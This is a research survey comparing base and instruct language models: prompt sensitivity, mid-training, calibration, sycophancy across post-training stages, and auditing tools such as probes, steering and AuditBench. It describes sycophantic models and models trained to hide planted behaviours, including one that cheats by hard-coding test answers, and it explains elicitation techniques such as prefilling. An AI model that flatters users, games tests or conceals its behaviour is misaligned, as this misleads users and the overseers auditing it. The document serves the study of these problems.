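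Another design gives both models the same worked examples. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base on plain prompts with the instruct version on chat prompts, and found that the word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's replies to introspective questions and 35% of the instruct model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template. It suggests few-shot examples in a matched format as a cleaner test, but did not run that test. However, examples can teach the base model the habit under study. If they are all polite and cautious, the base model's answers will probably be too.

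### Trying several wordings

One wording can make a capable base model look incapable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two base models that Qwen had built for mathematics. These are average scores on five sets of problems:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| A described conversation between a user and an assistant (the template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 7.9% | 0.0% |
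| Qwen's chat template for mathematics | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Suppose a post-trained version of the larger model scored 50%. The gain from post-training would be 50 points when measured against the base model's score on the second prompt and about 12 when measured against its score on the last, although the base model's weights are the same. Much of the 50-point gain would come from learning to answer in the second prompt's format. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that the choice of template significantly changed the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

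Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several wordings on each model and reporting all the scores. If they want to compare the models at their best, they should choose each model's wording using one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise the model with more wordings to choose from has more chances of a lucky result. Extra sensitivity to wording can also be a sign of what a model was trained on. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions, and when these made up more than 75% of the training mix, even a slight mismatch in prompt format led to very low scores.

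### Base models that have already seen instructions

Liu and colleagues got their best results by prompting with the question alone, which is surprising for a base model. They also gave six base models 500 mathematics questions without any template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen team had pretrained Qwen2.5-Math partly on question–answer pairs from its chat models' data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned each pair as one continuous text.

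Developers now often add such material in *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, carefully selected mix of data. They usually release the model from this stage as the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model of the same name, whose mid-training used 100 billion tokens. About 6.1 billion of these came from collections of instructions and answers, and about 8.3 billion were reasoning examples, many written by other AI models. The developers included both partly to prepare the model for post-training. They replaced the chat markers with blank lines, so the base model was trained on conversations without learning the chat template.

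The instruction data included 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a collection made for turning base models into assistants. Šekrst estimates that the whole instruction-tuning mix of OLMo 2 was smaller, at 0.65 billion tokens. The mid-training data also contained 5.9 billion tokens of Reddit discussions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In a trial, a mix containing half this material raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 3 points compared with web text alone. The difference between the released Olmo 3 base model and its instruct version therefore excludes what the base model had already learned from such data.

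Including some assistant data in pretraining does not necessarily make a base model talk like an assistant. Šekrst measured how likely OLMo 2 1B was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability stayed very low throughout pretraining, including at eight checkpoints from its later stage, and was 0.13% at the end. Instruction tuning raised it to 24.6%. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining data and about 2,664 times per billion in the instruction data, which helps explain the increase. But this test covers one phrase in one small model, and the developers of Olmo 3 included instruction data more deliberately than they had for OLMo 2.

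The effects of mid-training may also appear only after post-training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, before any post-training, on extra documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely in one specially named context and normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in that context, and tested it without those prompts. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. The result did not hold reliably for smaller and larger models in the same family. Still, it shows that researchers comparing a base model with an instruct model can attribute behaviour to post-training alone when it also depends on earlier training.

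Checkpoints from before mid-training help separate these stages. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists such checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B and 32B, from the untrained network to the end of the first stage of pretraining. A researcher can give the same test to the last of these checkpoints, to the released base model and to the instruct model, and see at which stage a behaviour appears.

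Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes something similar for a model with 400 billion weights. Its "TrueBase" checkpoint was saved after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before any instruction data, while the ordinary base model was trained on the full 17 trillion. Differences between them could come from the instruction data, the extra 7 trillion tokens or the gradual lowering of the learning rate late in training, so this comparison isolates the effect of the instruction data less well.

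Even TrueBase may have been trained on text that chatbots wrote, because such text is now common on the web. Milička and colleagues note that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. They compare OpenAI's older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air.

### Which models have a base version to test

Several recent open-weight releases include a base model, though not always at every size:

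| Release | Base models available |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B, with checkpoints from before mid-training |
| Trinity Large | 400B, with a checkpoint from before the instruction data |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B |
| Qwen3.5 | Several sizes, including 9B and 35B |
| Largest models of the latest Qwen generations | None, according to Binz and colleagues |

Qwen2.5-72B, from an older generation, best predicted people's responses in Binz and colleagues' study. Without base versions of the largest newer Qwen models, the researchers could not check whether a newer base model of that size would do better, or how much post-training had changed those models. Evidence from smaller pairs of base and instruct models may not apply to them.

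This comparison is harder still with closed models, because their developers usually offer only the finished assistant. A base model would be a poor product for most customers, since it may continue a question instead of answering it and has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Milička and colleagues describe davinci-002 as the last available model in its OpenAI family without reinforcement learning. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo in a mode that continues plain text, but that model had already been through reinforcement learning, so an API that accepts plain text does not necessarily give access to a base model.

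When a closed model's base model isn't available, an older or open base model can't replace it, because it would differ from the closed model in more than post-training. Researchers also can't run the closed instruct model without its chat template, because a chat API adds the template to every request. They can still put worked examples and different wordings in the user's message and measure how much these change the model's answers, but they can't find out how the model answered before post-training.

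## What comparisons of base and instruct models have found

Many studies that compare a base model with its instruct version look for something the model loses in post-training. The largest measured how well models predict what people do.

### Predicting people's responses

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript is a plain-text record of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response they gave. In one experiment, participants press one key if a word exists in English and another if it does not. One participant correctly accepts "bloodshed" and rejects "bunkpunk", but wrongly rejects "seaplane".

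As in pretraining, a model's penalty for each response is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that response. Its score is the average of these penalties, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), so lower scores are better. A model does badly if it is sure of the correct answer and people often get it wrong. Suppose 70% of people accept "seaplane" and 30% reject it. These are invented scores for two models:

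| Model | Probability of "accept" | NLL when a person accepts | NLL when a person rejects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

Model B knows English better, but model A is the better model of these people.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The base model scored better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-72B, was also a base model. Its average NLL was 1.557, so it typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 21%.

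They reported the size of the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores:

d = (average NLL of post-trained model − average NLL of base model) / standard deviation

They calculated d separately for each experiment and then averaged the results:

| Further training | Average d | Chance that a random score from the base model beats a random score from the post-trained model |
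|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 54% |
| Images | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and it would be 50% if there were no difference. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so all three effects are very small.

Small effects can still be reliable. Some responses are much harder to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. If a post-trained model did worse by 0.1 on every response and the standard deviation was 0.9, d would be only 0.11. The base model would predict every response better, but the improvement would be small compared with the difference between an easy response and a hard one. The results are therefore a good reason for researchers who simulate participants to prefer a base model, but they don't show that instruct models are useless for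 the purpose.

The difference appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the mistakes and shortcuts typical of human reasoning. They did not test either explanation.

Describing the participant also hardly helped models predict individuals. Many researchers give an instruct model a persona to make it more human-like. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality and, where available, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from a d of −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and instruct models. Personas may still make a model's answers resemble those of a whole population.

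### More than overconfidence

Overconfidence may account for part of the difference in NLL, but post-training must also have changed which response some models favoured. In the example above, model B prefers the same answer as model A but is overconfident. If this were the only effect of post-training, post-trained models would pick people's most common response as often as base models do, and would do worse only on NLL. Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's top choice matched the person's in experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models matched less often.

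The gap has grown in newer models. For instruct versions of Qwen, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if the instruct models also got better at predicting people, but more slowly. Binz and colleagues read the trend as a sign that newer post-training methods move models further from human behaviour. That is plausible, but the developer changed pretraining as well as post-training between generations.

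Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments that were not in its training data, it predicted people better than before the fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This improvement is about twice the size of the loss from reasoning training, though the standard error allows values from roughly 0.08 to 0.48. The effect of further training evidently depends on what it rewards, and developers train assistants to give good answers, which people in experiments often don't give.

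### Confidence and calibration

The overconfidence that Binz and colleagues considered as an explanation occurs in other tests. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three matched pairs of base and instruct models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: grade-school science, common sense, and MMLU. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal for every option). The instruct model's probabilities were more concentrated in all nine comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the base model scored 0.430 and the instruct model 0.131.

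More concentrated probabilities would be an improvement if the model were also right more often. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, Proskurina and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

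Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The result, the expected calibration error, is 0 for perfect calibration. They calculated it once from token probabilities and once from the percentages that the models stated when asked. These are the results on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
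|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 71.8% | 59.8% | 4.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 71.7% | 68.7% | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B base | 59.6% | 84.9% | 1.2 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 59.7% | 91.5% | 22.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 68.4% | 91.8% | 5.9 | 23.7 |

Mistral is the clearest case. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points. Calibration error rose in all nine comparisons across the three tests, though for Llama on the science questions it rose only from 8.0 to 8.5.

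Stated confidence, which often matches token probabilities poorly, shows a different pattern. It rose in all nine comparisons, but its calibration error fell in six. On the science questions, both versions of Llama were right 82.2% of the time. The base model's stated confidence averaged 49.2%, far too low, and the instruct model's averaged 90.4%, somewhat too high. The error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 because the instruct model's overconfidence was smaller than the base model's underconfidence. A paper reporting that post-training harms calibration therefore has to specify which kind of confidence it measured. Even the base models' stated figures may reflect a poor grasp of the question about confidence, since they had not been trained to answer it.

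### Variety

Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for each answer. In all nine comparisons, the instruct model's explanations resembled one another more closely than the base model's. Differences in the chosen answer or in length alone could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the test on the common-sense questions where both versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to matching lengths. The difference shrank, by more than half for Qwen and Llama, but remained for all three pairs.

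Within a single explanation, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three. An instruct model can use a rich vocabulary in one explanation and still write nearly the same explanation every time.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* examined how varied models' messages are when they write the human side of a conversation. Each model wrote the human's next message eight times at each of 4,185 points in five collections of English dialogues, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and travel planning. For three of the collections, the researchers compared the model's messages with the real ones using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts contain the same kinds of text in similar proportions. A model that always wrote the same plausible message would score badly, because it would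 miss most of what people write. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the instruct models scored substantially lower. On Reddit, in every pair of base and instruct models, the base model's eight messages also differed more from one another in both wording and meaning.

In one of the travel-planning dialogues, the user has a private list of wishes, one of which is outdoor seating. When the assistant asks how the user is, the real person and the base model both reply that they are fine. The instruct model adds that it is in town for the day and would like places with outdoor seating that are careful about COVID. On average, instruct models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 of the listed wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Part of this difference comes from the counting, which was done by another AI model. That model was more likely to count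 a wish when the message repeated the wording on the list, as the instruct models tended to do. The instruct models had also been explicitly told to simulate a user, which may have made them more likely to act on the list at once.

The researchers labelled each message in a set of booking dialogues by its function, such as requesting or giving information, and compared how often each function and each sequence of functions occurred. The base model was closer to people in most pairs, but the instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B was clearly closer than its base model on single messages and about equal to it on sequences of two or three.

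Base models also sometimes drift off topic. The researchers therefore tried a *tandem* model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an instruct model picks one without editing it. The tandem model scored almost the same as the base models on MAUVE, and the functions of its messages were the closest to those of people's messages. The instruct model's narrow range of output apparently did little harm when it only chose between messages.

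Milička and colleagues found a similar advantage in written style. They scored texts on six dimensions that linguists use to distinguish kinds of writing, such as how narrative or persuasive a text is. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human originals of all the models they tested. Its continuations differed from the real second half of each text about as much as the first half did. The instruct version failed completely on some texts. In Czech, neither version of Llama produced usable text, nor did davinci-002, and an assistant model, Claude 3 Opus, did best. A base model's closeness to human writing thus depends on how much text in that language it was trained on. Nearly all the evidence on variety comes from English.

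### Where instruct models do as well or better

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found no sign that post-training damages what models have learned about people, even if it moves them away from human behaviour. They used large surveys of the US population to test whether models' outputs reflect how common something is in a particular group, such as diabetes among people of a certain age, sex and income. They compared the base and instruct versions of five models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families on 94 such tasks. In every pair, the instruct version scored at least as well as the base version overall, although it did worse on some individual tasks.

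The scores were poor throughout. A score of 100 means that the survey data cannot distinguish the model's figures from the real ones, and 0 means that the model did no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for every group or 0% for every group. For example, if the true rate were 20% for every group and a model estimated 35%, it would be off by 15 points. The better of the two guesses, 0%, would be off by 20, so the model would score about 25. On the 94 tasks, the best instruct model averaged 17 when the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers and 33 when they asked for a percentage. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving every group the national average would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge, but a real difference would be hard to detect with scores this low.

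This result does not contradict Psych-201, because the tasks differ. A model could correctly estimate that 30% of people reject "seaplane" and still give that rejection a probability of 5% in a transcript. Plečko and colleagues also asked direct questions, which suit instruct models better than transcripts do.

Hanna and Ameisen found that base models can do better than instruct models on one task and worse on another that looks similar. They tested whether Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose a short word that agrees with a word they will write later. In one task, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". In the other, four of five dogs have gone away, so the model should continue "Now there" with "is" because the next word is "1".

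| Task | Common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "a": base and instruct about equal | "an": base slightly better from 1.7 billion weights upwards |
| "is" or "are" | "are": both good | "is": only the larger instruct models good |

The base models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the right number even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen think the training data explains the different results on the two tasks, because the first resembles ordinary text while the second involves mathematics, which developers emphasise in post-training. If so, neither base models nor instruct models plan better in general, and a study with only one of these tasks would have been misleading.

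### Where the assistant's character comes from

The studies described so far compare how two models behave. Researchers who have the weights can also take something from inside the instruct model and try it in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* did this to find out whether an assistant's character is new or builds on characters that the base model had already learned from human writing.

The researchers first had three instruct models play 275 roles, among them a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the model's activations during the answers and averaged them, which gave one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the two:

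v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation over all the roles)

The most important difference among the role vectors ran in nearly the same direction. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits were at the other. The assistant was close to the evaluator end.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of v to a model's activations while it writes. Steering the instruct models away from the assistant made them more likely to claim a human name and a life story, and steering Llama or Gemma further produced mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. The models also moved along the axis without steering. They stayed near the assistant's end in long simulated conversations about coding, but drifted away when the user talked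 about emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI.

Only one of these three models, Gemma 2 27B, has an openly available base version. The researchers also used Llama 3.1 70B, which has one too. They steered both base models with the axis from the matching instruct version and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening and steering strength. Steering towards the assistant made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and a spiritual or religious purpose much less often. The characters also called themselves friendly, kind and helpful more often. Gemma's characters became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

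The characters in these completions were generally helpful people, not AI systems. The researchers conclude that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human types already present in the base model, and later adds other associations, such as being an AI. The steering supports the first part of this conclusion well, because the direction had a sensible effect in a model that had not been post-trained. It does not show that the base model would use the direction without being steered.

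A second result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the instruct version's answers, they found nearly the same main differences between roles. However, both models had processed the same text, which could explain some of the similarity.

*Refusal directions*, vectors that make a model more or less likely to decline a request, seem to transfer better from instruct models to base models than the reverse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful requests, and in which a refusal direction from an instruct model also worked in its base model. In the paper's own experiments, a direction from the base model had only a limited effect on the post-trained models, whose own refusal directions had changed. Testing only the first transfer might have suggested that refusal works the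 same way in both. Together, the results suggest that post-training started from something the base model had and changed it substantially. The Assistant Axis experiments tested directions from instruct models in base models but not the reverse, so post-training may have changed the assistant's character in the same way without those experiments showing it.

### Sycophancy

A model is *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. Many researchers attribute this to preference alignment, because people who rate replies tend to favour ones that agree with them. Comparisons of base and instruct models test part of this explanation, and the results depend on the kind of sycophancy.

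Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In the first test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly and the user then objects, at first simply and later with arguments and a citation. The second asks for a view on politics, philosophy or AI research after the user has given their own. In the third, the user wants personal advice, and another model judges whether the reply flatters them or avoids telling them what to do. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

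| Test | SmolLM3 3B, base → final | Olmo 3 7B, base → final | Tülu 3 8B, base → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

All three models became less sycophantic on the first test and more sycophantic on the other two. The base models' figures are less certain than the rest because these models often produced incoherent text, which the researchers had to leave out.

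*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about giving up correct answers. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints descended from four base models on multiple-choice questions and read the probability each model gave to each option. When they replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did.

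Several differences in method could explain this. Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and gave the model new arguments to consider, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. But these differences may not explain everything, since Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which small base models gave way to a bare objection about half the time.

Yao and colleagues found a second kind of sycophancy already present in base models. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, every base model shifted towards B. The shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than from someone described as usually wrong.

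They measured this shift separately from changes of answer, because the two measures can support different conclusions. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a log-probability 0.5 higher than B's (odds of about 1.6 to 1), and its instruct version gives it one 3 higher (about 20 to 1). If the claim reduces both leads by 1, the base model switches to B and the instruct model does not. A count of changed answers would make the instruct model look less easily swayed, although the claim moved both by the same amount. Instruct models usually do have larger leads for their answers, which may have contributed to the falls in Yang and colleagues' first test.

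Work on internal mechanisms fits the idea that post-training strengthens something already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions share an architecture, so the same head can be found in both. The ten early heads that contributed most to agreement in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because picking the ten strongest heads in one model favours that model. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the instruct model.

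### What a difference between two models proves

If a base model and the instruct model made from it get the same prompts on the same software, and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, then post-training as a whole changed the score. The comparison doesn't show which step did it. Yang and colleagues' results make this unusually clear, because agreement with the user's opinion rose by almost the same amount in all three models. These are the changes in percentage points:

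| Model | Base to final | Instruction tuning | Preference alignment | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +20.3 | +20.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +21.9 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +21.4 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |

In SmolLM3, the whole increase came during instruction tuning. In Olmo 3, more than half came during the last step, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection with flattery. A researcher with only the base and final versions would have seen three nearly identical results and might have looked for a single cause.

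Post-training steps can also work against each other. In the test of giving up correct answers, Olmo 3's rate fell from 78.4% to 60.5% with instruction tuning, then rose to 63.8% with preference alignment and to 67.9% in the last step. Comparing only the base and final versions shows that post-training made the model give up correct answers less often overall. It doesn't show that the last two steps made the model worse, which a developer who wanted to improve it further would need to know. Equal scores for a base and final version could also hide two large changes that cancelled out.

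Across all three tests and models, preference alignment raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference alignment was not the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but weaker evidence about other companies' assistants, which may have had much more training on human ratings.

Comparing checkpoints after every training step does not separate the effects of that step's data, training method and settings, and a step's effect may depend on what came before. Preference alignment might have raised SmolLM3's agreement more if instruction tuning had not already brought it to 91.8%. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow down the cause by measuring how strongly each training dataset activated a direction associated with sycophancy. In all three models, the four datasets with the highest scores came from instruction tuning. They call this suggestive,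 not proof. Proving that a dataset made the model more sycophantic would require repeating the training without it and running the tests again.

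## Tests of what access to a model's internals adds

Besides comparing the outputs of two versions, researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations, change them while it generates text, or train it further. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need these methods. One reason they gave is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Several groups have since run experiments that bear on this argument. To know the right answer in advance, they planted a behaviour in a model, then counted how often people or AI agents with different kinds of access found it.

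### Probes, steering and fine-tuning as evidence

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

The terms h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the network, usually thousands of numbers. For example, with only two activations, 2.0 and 0.5, weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and b = −1, the total is 1.0 and the probability is 73%.

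The researcher finds the probe's weights from labelled examples. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used 306 pairs of examples. In one pair, the model says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to give false information. They then set the threshold so that the probe would flag only 1% of a large set of ordinary replies.

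A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two cases, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies deception. In the blue whale pair, for example, the statement is true both times, so the label depends only on the instruction.

If steering changes a model's replies, as it did in the Assistant Axis experiments, the added vector has a causal effect on them. But steering can produce behaviour that the model would never show without it, so a confession from a steered model may be false.

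Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden skill. If training on a handful of examples greatly improves a model's performance on a task, and so few examples could hardly have taught the skill, the model probably had it already. This inference gets weaker as the number of examples grows.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to activations might add, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to users' politics. Queries can only turn up individual cases where it does or doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt. In practice, a classifier might also fail because it was too simple or because the auditor looked at the wrong layer.

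### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with planted behaviours. All the models played a fictional AI called PRISM-4. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from chats in which an assistant behaved that way, and two from 40,000 documents describing how PRISM-4 behaved. The models often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only good replies, with the confessions edited out. The stricter version also trained the models to avoid the original confessions.

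The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, write system prompts and continue a conversation. In all but one of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool:

- *Three unusual ways of getting text.* The agent could have the model continue raw text without a chat template, write the user's next message, or continue a reply whose first words the agent had chosen (prefilling).
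- *Scaffolded versions of the same three.* A second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The agent could give it a hint about what to look for.
- *Petri*, an automated auditing program. The agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri had already held with the target.
- *Five white-box tools.* Two were forms of steering. The logit lens shows which tokens the activations in a middle layer would predict. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features with descriptions in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

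After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times on each target with each set-up, or 896 times per set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, user's message or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
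| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded writing of the user's message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion succeeded mostly on models that had learned from documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with stricter training. Since each of the four training types has 14 models, its average on models that had learned from chats must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given plain text to continue, so the tool partly recovers the training data. For a behaviour that nobody planted, the training data may contain no such documents.

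The effect of the white-box tools also depended on the training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Chats | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Chats | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so a change of three or four points could come from a few behaviours or from chance. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the milder training, and this may have improved the results in the first two rows.

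White-box tools could still reveal behaviours that chatting missed. One was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the version in the first row, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it also found it in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

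AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The agent also was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right.

### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Some tools produced clear evidence that the agents failed to use. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested a tool by itself, they could show a classifier the tool's output and the true behaviour, and ask whether the output was evidence of the behaviour. The agents' task was harder because they first had to think of the behaviour. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and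 missed the cheating.

Agents also often made little use of their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where agents had unscaffolded text completion, they never used it. When agents prefilled responses, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agents. Those that read the Petri summaries tested the target only about a third as often as those that could only chat, and half of the runs with summaries spent their tests on ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these too.

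AuditBench measures a tool, its scaffolding and an agent together, so its results can't be used to rank kinds of access. With the same access, text completion succeeded about 35% of the time without scaffolding and 58.0% with it. Three of the five white-box tools returned results from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas the scaffolded tools could run 100 new prompts to test the agent's latest idea. No set-up included a scaffolded version of ordinary chat. If one had, and it had done nearly as well as scaffolded text completion, that would have shown that most of the gain came from trying more prompts. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the white-box tools.

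### Black-box access and chat-only access

The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they use only text. But they require control of the raw prompt, including the chat template markers, and customers of a chat service normally do not have that control.

| Technique | What the model reads | Through a chat API |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Plain text with no markers | Not possible, because the API adds the template |
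| Writing the user's message | A conversation that ends with the marker for a user's turn | Not possible, for the same reason |
| Prefilling | The marker for the assistant's turn and the first words of a reply | Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards return an error |

A customer of these services is therefore in the position of the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time, rather than the one that succeeded 58.0%. These percentages are for AuditBench's models and would differ for others, but a paper that reports what "black-box" methods can do may be describing methods that no customer of a closed model can use.

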